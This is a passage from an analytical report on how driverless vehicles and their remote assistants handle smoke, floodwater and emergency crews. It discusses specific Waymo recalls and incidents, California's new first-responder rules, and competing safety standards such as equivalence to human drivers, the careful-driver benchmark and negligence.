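An assistant looking at smoke depends on the same sensors that led to the truck's request. If the software receives only a grey blur from the camera, so does the assistant, who cannot smell the fire, feel the heat or walk forward to look. The assistant also has little context. Waymo's *Advice, not control* explains that the robotaxi company's assistants respond to specific requests from the car and do not watch it continuously. A driver who reaches the smoke has been watching the road for the last mile, while an assistant may have been dealing with a car in another city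 ten seconds earlier.

However, a remote person can know things that the vehicle does not. They can check whether the highway patrol has closed the road, look through the cameras of a vehicle further ahead or telephone the fire service. They are also likely to understand a bystander's gestures. It would therefore make sense for the specification to have the truck ask about closures, gestures and signs. If the truck instead sends a picture of smoke and asks "Is it safe to drive into this?", the person is likely to guess.

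### Delay, workload and lost connections

The senator's office asked seven companies how long their assistants take to respond. The table gives the one-way transmission delays that the office reported, in milliseconds.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 | not given |
| Waymo, assistants abroad | 250 | not given |
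| Nuro | 200 | not given |
| Motional | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | not given |
| Zoox | not given | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | not given | not given |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Most remote assistants don't drive the cars, but Tesla's staff can do so at up to 10 mph. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a dangerous delay for assistants who only give advice.

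The table also leaves out most of the wait. The senator had asked for the time from the vehicle's request until a human begins to deal with it, but the reported figures cover only the network delay. A truck at 65 mph travels only 15 metres even during a 500-millisecond round trip to an assistant abroad. If the assistant then takes ten seconds to open the request, study the picture and answer, the truck travels another 290 metres.

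A developer can calculate how long the truck can afford to wait. If it detects smoke at a distance D, needs a distance s to stop and is travelling at speed v, it must begin braking after

time to ask = (D − s) / v

At 65 mph the truck needs 114 metres to stop, assuming the same reaction time and braking as before. If it detects the smoke 400 metres away, it can wait about ten seconds for a person's answer and still stop before reaching the smoke. If it immediately slows at a gentle 2 metres per second squared to 30 mph and holds that speed, it can wait about 23 seconds. The truck should therefore slow down while it waits, and the specification should state what it does if no answer arrives in time.

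Workload also affects the wait. Waymo told the senator that it has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If all the cars are in service, each gets an average of 84 seconds of an assistant's time per hour. That may be plenty on an ordinary day, but nobody outside the companies can tell, because all seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles ask for help. Smoke is a hard case because one fire can affect many vehicles at once. If 300 cars ask for help at the same moment, all 70 assistants are free and each request takes a minute, the last cars will wait four minutes for an assistant.

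Tired staff will take longer or make more mistakes. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, three or four days in a row, with breaks away from the desk and a programme for reporting fatigue. Half of Waymo's assistants work abroad and need a local driving licence but not an American one. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a specialist team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle. In a large fire, stopped vehicles may therefore have to queue for that smaller team.

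The companies' main assurance is that the vehicle will reject dangerous advice. The senator's report challenges this with a case that the NTSB investigated, in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. The report does not establish why the assistant was wrong. A car can reject advice to drive into an object that it detects, but this car had requested help because its software could not confidently interpret the situation, so it had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. The truck would have the same problem if its software had mistaken smoke for mist.

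The companies give a better answer for lost connections, at least on paper. Several told the senator that their vehicles try to reach a minimal risk condition if they cannot contact an assistant in time. Aurora's truck, for example, would pull off the freeway. The vehicle therefore doesn't need the link for an ordinary stop. This doesn't help if the best available stopping place is a bad one, such as a smoke-filled lane with no shoulder, and the wildfire causing the smoke may also bring down the mobile network. The developer therefore has to test where the vehicle chooses to stop when the link is switched off.

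Remote assistance can still be useful despite these problems. Markey (2026), in a letter asking the federal vehicle regulator to investigate, acknowledged that assistants "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. The limit proposed earlier for a vision-language model also suits remote assistants. They may add caution at any time, but their advice alone should not clear the vehicle to speed up or enter smoke.

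### California's orders to leave

When a vehicle is in smoke, a firefighter standing beside it may have the best information. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules on 28 April 2026 that let first responders intervene. Companies must provide a two-way voice link to their vehicles, answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and give responders access to a manual override. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

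A tester can check the thirty-second limit with a stopwatch, and the British principles contain no number like it. But the limit only covers answering the call, so a company could pick up in ten seconds and then take ten minutes to move the car.

Local emergency officials can also send companies an electronic order that closes an area to driverless vehicles. Within two minutes of receiving it, a company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The order is a good trigger condition for a machine because it has a boundary and a start time, and the vehicle does not have to recognise the fire. Such an order would have been useful to the trooper on Interstate 75 who warned that the smoke could roll back.

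An earlier draft defined an "avoidance area" as a place where operating driverless vehicles was prohibited. California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2026) redefined it as an area that a manufacturer must direct its vehicles to leave or avoid. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that commenters had objected that the draft went beyond the state law behind the orders, which requires the manufacturer to issue a direction. The two-minute limit therefore applies to sending the instruction. The announcement adds that vehicles inside the area must exit and that violations can lead to permit restrictions or suspension, but it gives no deadline for the last vehicle to leave.

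Some of these requirements may not survive a legal challenge. Lawyers writing for Inside Global Tech caution that federal vehicle regulation may override design requirements such as the voice link.

An order to leave can also conflict with a vehicle's reasons for stopping. Suppose a robotaxi has pulled over because visibility is only five metres, and two minutes later its company relays an order to clear the area. The car may block fire engines if it stays, but moving risks driving over a hose or into a firefighter. The announcement does not rank the two duties. The developer could have the car stay put until a responder on the scene or an assistant in contact with one gives it a route, which requires someone to answer its call. The car would then move no faster than its clear distance allows.

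## What has gone wrong when driverless vehicles met floods, fires and emergency crews?

Driverless cars on American streets have already encountered floodwater, closed roads and police officers directing traffic by hand. When the cars handled these situations badly, recall papers and press reports often give enough detail to suggest which part of the judgement failed. That judgement has four steps, roughly in the order of section 392.14. The vehicle has to notice that something is wrong, assess how dangerous it is, choose what to do, and decide when to move again. The table applies these steps to five cases. Its entries are partly inference, because public accounts seldom include the software's records.

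| Case | Noticing | Assessing | Choosing | Moving again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car enters floodwater, San Antonio, April 2026 | Worked | May have failed | Slowed but did not stop | Not reached |
| Car blocks a lane beside floodwater, San Francisco, November 2026 | Worked | Unclear | Stopped in a lane that others needed | Stayed put |
| Cars enter closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026 | May have failed | Unclear | May have ranked the hazards wrongly | Not reached |
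| Car crashes after stopping for an officer, May 2026 | Worked | Worked | Worked | Moved too early |
| Cars block streets in a power cut, San Francisco, December 2025 | Worked | Sometimes needed a person to confirm | Waited for an answer | Delayed |

### The San Antonio flood

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross but drove on at reduced speed, according to Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a mandatory defect report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator. The flood swept the car away, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*, and Waymo later recovered it.

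The recall covered 3,791 driving systems, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. On faster roads, a car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable.

The car therefore detected the water. The form's entry for the cause is blank, so it is harder to tell what went wrong next. The software may have wrongly assessed the water as too shallow to matter, or it may have assessed the water as dangerous but had no rule to stop the car. These faults need different repairs, since a better estimate of depth would not help a car that lacks the rule.

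Section 392.14 has two levels of response, slowing and stopping, and the car only slowed. Slowing works well in smoke because a slower vehicle needs less road to stop. In a flood it helps only before the car reaches the water, by giving the sensors more time to determine the depth. A testable requirement might be that the car shall stop before standing water unless it has confirmed that the water is shallower than a set depth all the way across. The car would then stop when it was uncertain, instead of continuing as it did in San Antonio.

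The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. In May it was still developing the final remedy, and the regulator's acknowledgement of 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), instructed it to describe that remedy in an amended report. The interim limits narrow the cars' ODD, which makes encounters with deep water rarer but does not change what a car does in one. They therefore depend on somebody predicting where the water will be, and would not help with a burst water main on a dry day.

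### Floods after the recall

Despite the limits, a Waymo later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and the company then paused its service there, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026). CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that Waymo also paused service in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio that May.

Other cars made the opposite mistake by stopping and blocking traffic. In early May a Waymo in Austin stopped at water across the road, though witnesses told FOX 7 that human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. San Francisco had a worse case on 18 November, during the city's heaviest rain for that date since 1918. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes water spouting from manholes and flooding two lanes. A Waymo stopped in front of the water, in one of the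 few lanes that traffic could still use. *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the mayor counted at least five stranded Waymos that day. One passenger told a newspaper that staff tried for half an hour before they could move her car remotely to the right-hand lane.

A developer cannot correct both mistakes by adjusting one depth limit. A stricter limit would have stopped the car in San Antonio, but it would make more cars block lanes, as one did on Oak Street. The Oak Street car also needed a requirement for where to stop and how to get out of the way, for example by turning off before the flooded block.

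Waymo's staff also make part of this judgement for the cars. On 18 November they followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but did not pause the service until around 11 a.m., after some cars had become stuck. Before the next storm, on 23 November, they paused it at 4 a.m. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). It makes sense for staff to make this decision, because they can use a forecast to anticipate rain that no car has met yet. To make it a requirement, the company would have to specify how much forecast rain triggers a pause and what has to change before the cars go out again.

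### The letter of 8 July 2026

By the summer, the regulator was concerned about much more than floods. In an open letter to developers of driverless vehicles, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

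The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called the inability to detect such situations and respond appropriately a "functional insufficiency". Safety engineers use this term for a hazard that arises because a system's design or performance falls short although nothing has broken. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, divides these shortcomings into insufficient specification, such as having no requirement to stop for flares, and insufficient performance, such as a camera missing the flares when that requirement exists. In both cases the developer has something to fix, and it is no defence that every component worked as designed.

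Morrison also denied that emergency scenes are "edge cases", the industry's term for events so rare or extreme that a design may reasonably not cover them. A scene that is rare for one passenger can still be common across a fleet. *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo provides over half a million trips a week. If one trip in 10,000 (an invented figure) met an emergency scene, a passenger who rode once a day would typically wait decades to see one, but the fleet would meet more than 50 a week. A company that runs cars on city streets has to expect fire engines there, so I side with the regulator on this point.

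The letter is weaker evidence because it gives no dates, places or numbers. Smoke and fire appear only in a list joined by "or", so a reader cannot tell how many of the incidents involved either. The phrase "recognize and respond" also combines two steps, so it could describe a car that never detected a flare or one that detected it and drove on.

### Cars in the way of emergency crews

Most of the incidents that journalists have documented involve cars getting in the way of first responders. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six cases up to March 2026 in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo. In one case, a police officer was on the way to a mass shooting. In June another officer moved a Waymo that was blocking the road to a gas explosion at an apartment building.

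In these cases stopping may have been the right choice at first, but the cars then failed to clear the road when somebody needed it. An officer can move them, but Morrison told Stillman in an interview in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that crews arriving at an emergency are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off".

Morrison's letter promised meetings with developers by the end of July but, as Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) points out, it set no performance standard and named no company. On 30 July NHTSA opened a public docket to gather comments for new guidance on subjects including interactions with emergency responders and remote assistance. The same day it announced permission for Zoox, another robotaxi company, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle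 Framework* (2026) explains that a condition of this permission lets the agency update what the vehicles may do as the technology matures. That condition could give NHTSA more leverage over Zoox than the letter gives it over any company.

In Congress, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill that resembles his state's new response rules. It would require a hotline with a 30-second response standard and let officials close an area to driverless vehicles for up to 72 hours. NHTSA would have two years to set minimum standards for how the vehicles support emergency crews, and companies that do not comply would face civil penalties.

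### Closed lanes

The letter also listed cones, for which the official record is better. Waymo robotaxis in the Phoenix area drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, and seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones on 18 May, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo took its cars off freeways in May and issued a recall in June.

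The June filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), concerns driving at speed in freeway construction zones. According to The Washington Times, Waymo attributed the problem to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Failing to recognise the zone is a failure of noticing. Misplaced priority means that somebody had ranked conflicting duties badly, as with the stop rule and the drive-out rule in the tunnel. For instance, a car might enter a coned-off lane to keep away from a fast truck and endanger workers on foot.

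The cars returned to freeways in July. Between 1 October and 6 November they entered closed lanes eight more times. Waymo then narrowed its operating limits to reduce encounters with closures. Three days later, three more cars drove into coned-off lanes, as Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports. As with the floods, the new limits did not prevent every encounter, and the outcome then depended on the car's own response.

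California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that one car had tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. The car presumably detected the patrol vehicles, since it tried to pass them, but it seems to have treated them as slow traffic and not recognised their driving as an instruction. Waymo replied that the construction zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions, and also suspended freeway trips in its other markets.

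### The officer who disappeared from view

Later in November Waymo announced two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where officers direct traffic. Each recall covered Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

The second recall followed a crash on 8 May. AutoSpies, a car enthusiasts' site, gives the fullest account in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). The robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, also describes the car following the officer's directions until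 something blocked its view.

The car got three steps right and failed at the fourth. Its behaviour fits a rule that ties the stop to what the car can see at each moment:

always (halt signal visible → stopped)

When the officer disappears, the condition becomes false and the duty ends. A human driver assumes that the order still stands, which is closer to this:

always (halt signal → (stopped until released))

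The repair is the same as for the flickering fault warning on the burning train, but it needs an extra way to end the wait. An officer may walk away without waving anyone on, and the car would then wait for ever. "Released" could include a remote assistant's confirmation that the officer has left. Waymo completed its own software update on 6 November. AutoSpies reports that NHTSA and Waymo had been discussing how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control, one of the few visible results of the agency's talks with a developer.

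Driverless cars have made similar mistakes around school buses. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that on 22 September 2025 one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo updated its software, but according to The Straits Times, most of the violations NHTSA is now examining happened after the company said it had deployed the fix.

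### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo robotaxis stopped and blocked streets, and the company paused its service. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant. During the power cut, there were so many requests at once that some cars waited too long for an answer.

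Each request may have been reasonable, since a single car that checks with a person before crossing a dark junction loses a few seconds. If Waymo's explanation is right, the designers mistakenly treated the requests as independent, when one failed substation can cause hundreds of them. A test with one car and one dark signal would not have revealed the problem, because it appears only when there are more requests than the staff on duty can handle.

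### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

In all the cases so far, the cars noticed at least part of what was in front of them. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns whether the car notices a hazard at all. The agency opened it in October 2024, after four crashes in which a Tesla using the company's Full Self-Driving software had entered an area where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the cars killed a pedestrian.

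Full Self-Driving required a human driver to supervise it, so these were not driverless cars. But the investigators' main question was whether the system can detect when its cameras no longer see enough and respond appropriately, and that applies to any automated vehicle. Tesla relies mainly on cameras, which lose contrast in fog and dust, and has no lidar to check them against. If the software does not detect the loss, it cannot warn the supervising driver, who has to notice the danger alone.

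### How often do such scenes go well?

These cases don't show how often driverless vehicles handle a flood or a fire engine correctly. They became public because something went wrong and somebody filmed it, complained or filed a report, whereas a robotaxi that pulls over for an ambulance and then drives on attracts no attention.

The eleven closed-lane entries in October and November are hard to judge without knowing how many closed lanes Waymo's cars met. If they met 100 closed freeway lanes in those weeks, they entered 11 per cent of them. If they met 100,000, they entered about one in 9,000. The first rate would be alarming, but the second might compare well with human drivers, who also drive into closed lanes and floodwater. Waymo did publish a count of encounters after the power cut, saying that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That suggests most crossings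 went well, but the count is the company's own and does not include how long the cars waited or how many vehicles they held up.

Overall crash rates do not show how well driverless cars handle floods, fires and emergency crews, because nearly all the miles counted are ordinary driving. A car could have an excellent crash record and still respond badly to every fire it met. Waymo's prominence in these cases does not mean that its competitors do better, since it runs by far the largest fleet and so has the most chances to fail in public.

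The cases are better evidence about whether the fixes worked. Cars entered floodwater after the interim limits took effect, entered closed lanes after the return to freeways, and passed school buses after the software update. Those measures were therefore incomplete, whatever the total number of encounters.

Regulators could ask companies to count every emergency scene their vehicles meet and report how each one ended. The count would be more reliable if it started from records that the vehicles do not produce, such as fire dispatch logs and highway closure notices, and matched them with the vehicles' positions at the time. A count based on the vehicles' own records would miss the worst failures, because a vehicle that fails to notice a scene will not record it.

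## How good must the machine's judgement be?

A regulator needs a pass mark to decide whether driverless vehicles handle emergency scenes well enough, even if it has a complete count of the scenes they meet. Suppose a robotaxi fleet meets smoke across the road 1,000 times in a year and has two collisions there (invented figures). The regulator could compare the fleet with the drivers it replaced or with a careful and competent driver. It could also limit how many people the fleet may hurt, regardless of how human drivers perform.

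### Three pass marks

Equivalence means the machine must do at least as well as the person it replaces. Britain's rail regulator applies this test when it requires unattended trains to have evacuation plans at least as effective as having staff aboard. American law has a similar test for vehicles that don't meet every federal safety standard. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that one ground for exempting such a vehicle is that its overall safety level is at least equal to that of nonexempt vehicles.

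The best argument for equivalence is that it leaves passengers and bystanders no worse off, without requiring anyone to agree on how much risk is acceptable in general. Equivalence also suits tasks that people already perform to a known standard. For example, a railway can compare how long an evacuation takes with and without an attendant aboard.

Equivalence to a human operator is harder to apply as a standard on the road, because car drivers differ by age, experience and country, and somebody has to choose which driver to compare with. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, point out that it may be simpler to describe the average behaviour of highly trained staff who follow procedures, as in a nuclear power plant. Equivalence also preserves the faults of the people replaced. For example, a machine equivalent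 to the Washington Metro's controllers in 2015 would send trains carrying passengers to look for smoke, as they did.

The careful and competent driver is a stricter comparison, because it leaves out people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for at least this level. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes it as the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely. The main argument for using it is that people and machines would then be held to the same standard, which courts already know how to apply.

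The phrase still needs a definition. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that people at workshops held for the UK government often found it somewhat ambiguous and described good driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific version, which refers to someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Researchers could find such people and put them in a simulator, but nothing suggests that they have more practice driving in smoke than anyone else.

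An absolute limit doesn't depend on a comparison with human operators. The European rail engineers set such limits, for example one failure in a billion hours for a function whose failure could kill many people. An absolute limit does not loosen if human driving gets worse, and engineers can divide it among the parts of a system. But a single limit for all driving can hide poor performance in smoke. Suppose the limit is one death per billion miles, and one mile in 100,000 is smoky (both figures are invented). If the fleet were perfectly safe everywhere else, it could kill one person per 10,000 smoky miles and still comply. Smoke would need its own limit, and someone would have to justify the figure.

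### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorways. It includes a reference driver model, a mathematical description of a careful human driver that sets the standard for passing. Thieme and colleagues mention the model as a way to compare behaviour without waiting for cars to drive an enormous number of miles.

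When another car cuts in, the modelled driver goes through four stages:

- The risk becomes noticeable when the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
- The driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk.
- The driver takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
- Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car doing a steady 30 km/h begins to cut in. With these values, the modelled careful driver needs a gap of about 17 metres to avoid a collision. If the gap is 20 metres, the automated car must avoid the collision too. If it is 12 metres, the modelled driver would have crashed, so the automated car does not fail for crashing. A tester can repeat the calculation for any combination of speed and gap.

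Smoke has no equivalent of the 0.375 metres, because a plume thickens gradually and crosses no line at a definite moment. The model also covers only how the driver reacts to a risk that is already visible, whereas in smoke the most important decision comes earlier.

For example, a car enters smoke at 60 km/h with 25 metres of visibility, and a stopped car appears 25 metres ahead. The modelled driver needs about 42 metres to stop and hits the car at about 57 km/h. If a tester used the model as the pass mark, the collision would count as unavoidable, although a careful driver would have slowed down before entering the smoke. The regulation separately requires the system to adapt its speed to conditions such as bad weather, but the model does not specify that speed. The model also assumes good grip, which a loaded truck on wet asphalt does not have. It does not cover where to stop or when to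 set off again.

A reference model for smoke would have to start with the speed a careful driver chooses at each level of visibility. The stopping formula gives an upper limit for that speed, but not when a careful driver would leave the road.

### Where the British, UN and American rules stand

The UK government published its draft statement of safety principles in June 2026. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) gave 9 September as the closing date for comments and expected the final version to go before Parliament in 2027. In October the government was about to analyse the responses, according to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* from techUK, a technology trade body. The full legal regime should follow in the second half of 2027. Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road* explains that vehicles in the UK's pilot scheme must already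 be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver.

Three of the ten draft principles apply directly to smoke and emergencies. A vehicle should adapt its driving to road and weather conditions and "maintain safe margins". It should detect instructions from emergency services and respond safely. It should also recognise the limits of its design and have a strategy for when it may exceed them. The draft does not mention smoke or fire and gives no figure for visibility, so a developer would have to interpret "safe margins" much as they would "extreme caution".

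The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it. Early British deployments will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, and crash figures will be available only after the vehicle is on the road. The department chose a standard based on behaviour instead, because an assessor can test behaviour before authorisation. Two government agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. This is a sensible way to assess ordinary driving, but if there is no smoke during the test, the examiner can't see how the vehicle would respond to it.

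techUK's members stand to gain from rules that are easy to meet, and techUK supports using behaviours instead of numbers. It also asked for further guidance and for assessors to apply the principles flexibly. Flexibility is reasonable for a car that briefly crosses a line to pass an obstacle. But if the guidance doesn't specify what a pass looks like in smoke, the assessor will have to use judgement in place of the driver.

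On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, a global technical regulation and a matching UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as number 185. The United States, China, Japan and Europe voted in favour. UN News (2026) reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the UK's transport department had expected early 2027. The later date looks more likely for the UN Regulation, since a notice to member countries still calls it a draft (United Nations, 2026), and those countries can object or decline to apply it.

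Under the UN Regulation, an automated vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to the Department for Transport. Manufacturers must have a safety management system, present a structured safety case and report on how their vehicles perform in service. Draft guidance offers explanations and examples to help apply the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but creates no new obligations. The general standard sets no speed for a given visibility, so the manufacturer must argue in its safety case that it chose the speed a careful driver would choose.

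The United States is at an earlier stage. NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it was starting work on its planned performance standards, which by law must be worded in objective terms. "Extreme caution" would not meet that requirement, so a federal standard that covered smoke would need something like a measured visibility and a maximum speed.

So far, the agency's most specific proposals on visibility would remove requirements. One would exempt automated vehicles without manual controls from the rules on windscreen wipers and defogging. That makes sense for glass nobody needs to look through, but the agency's summary includes no matching requirement to keep cameras and lidar clear.

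### What Waymo's crash rate shows

The best evidence that driverless cars can match human drivers comes from ordinary traffic. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four urban areas between 2021 and 2024. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund.

Driverless-car companies had to report almost any contact, even a scraped underside, whereas human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. To make the two comparable, the researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes on public roads and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They found that only 22 per cent would have been reported, even counting the doubtful cases. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars. The table compares crashes per million miles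 and leaves out freeways, where Waymo did not yet run driverless cars.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

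Waymo's rate is still 67 per cent lower when the human rates are weighted by its mileage in each city, so the overall result does not depend on Waymo having driven more in some cities than in others. The study is a preprint and relies on the researchers' judgement about which crashes count, but earlier studies that used other methods reached similar results. Waymo also had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, partly because 31 of the 64 cars were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt.

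David Harkey, the institute's president, concluded in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". That seems a fair reading for city streets in ordinary conditions. Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a driverless fleet safe. Their study compares Waymo with a human average that includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it does not test whether Waymo matches a careful and competent driver.

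The average is also almost useless for judging how the cars drive in smoke. Suppose one mile in 100,000 involves smoke or fire (an invented figure). In 50 million miles, Waymo's cars would have driven 500 such miles. Even if they crashed on those miles 100 times as often as the average human driver, the expected number of crashes would be 0.2. The overall rate would hardly change, and there would probably be no crash to investigate.

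The study records whether the road was wet or dark, but not whether there was fog or smoke. Two of the 64 crashes happened on wet roads. Nobody published how many miles the cars drove on wet roads, so the researchers could not calculate a wet-road crash rate either.

A crash rate also leaves out bad decisions that cause no crash. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine, or drives between cones without hitting anyone, adds to the miles driven but not to the crash count. Most of the failures around emergency crews described earlier would therefore have left Waymo's crash rate unchanged or slightly lowered it.

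### Judging single acts

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) accept that an automated vehicle should be at least as safe overall as a human driver, but argue that a good average should not excuse a bad decision. Koopman is an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and Widen is a law professor at the University of Miami.

Koopman and Widen propose judging what the software does by the standard of negligence that applies to human drivers. Negligence means failing to take the care that a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances. Courts apply it to one act at a time, so a driver with a perfect 40-year record is still at fault for running a red light while drunk. Similarly, they argue, saving 1,000 lives does not excuse a homicide. If software drives negligently, Koopman and Widen would hold the manufacturer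 responsible.

A court can apply the standard to smoke without fleet statistics. If a truck drives into a dense plume at 65 miles an hour and hits a stopped car, the court can ask whether a prudent driver would have slowed down, and one recording may be enough to answer. The flood in San Antonio is similar, because a person who knowingly drove into water that might be impassable could hardly claim to have been careful. A single mistake also matters more in software than in a person, because every vehicle with the same software is likely to repeat it.

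Koopman and Widen also object to improving average safety by shifting risk from one group to another. Total deaths could fall while more firefighters or road workers were killed, and they expect the public to reject that. Under a similar principle in the British draft, vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. Regulators would therefore need to count harm to people at emergency scenes separately.

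The negligence standard has two weaknesses as a pass mark. First, "ordinary prudence" is as vague as "extreme caution", and a court usually decides what it required only after somebody has been hurt. A developer can learn from past judgments, but cannot derive a speed from the definition. Second, the meaning of "the same circumstances" is unclear for a machine. If a truck's radar could detect a car that no human could see, comparing the truck with a prudent human would excuse a collision it could have avoided. I would hold the truck to what its equipment made possible, because otherwise the developer has no legal incentive to use the radar well.

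### The cost of waiting

The main reply to Koopman and Widen is that people die while a safer system waits for approval. They attribute a version of it to Kalra and Groves (2017), whose report popularised the idea that a system only 10 per cent safer than human drivers should go into use. Suppose human drivers would kill 1,000 people a year on the journeys a fleet could take over, and the fleet would kill 900. If a regulator holds the fleet back for three years to improve its behaviour in smoke, 300 more people die. Even if smoke would have caused 15 of the fleet's 2,700 deaths in that time, the delay leads to far more deaths than the fault would have.

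The UK government makes a milder form of this argument: it expects that a standard above "careful and competent" would delay deployment and its safety benefits. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of an association of American state safety officials complains that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

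The arithmetic is sound if the fleet is safer, but it is hard to know early on whether it causes fewer deaths. At the human rate in the IIHS study, Waymo's cars would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over their 50 million miles, and they were involved in none. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of having none. The much stronger evidence on injuries suggests that Waymo's cars also cause fewer deaths, but a single software error that affected many cars at once could change that.

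The disagreement is also narrower than it appears, because holding a company responsible for a negligent act does not require keeping its whole fleet off the road. A regulator can let the cars run in ordinary conditions, restrict them where fires are burning and order a repair when one of them handles smoke badly. This keeps most of the fleet's benefit. Some cars will still meet unexpected smoke, so before the fleet starts, the developer must at least show that the cars can get out of it safely.

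### The missing baseline

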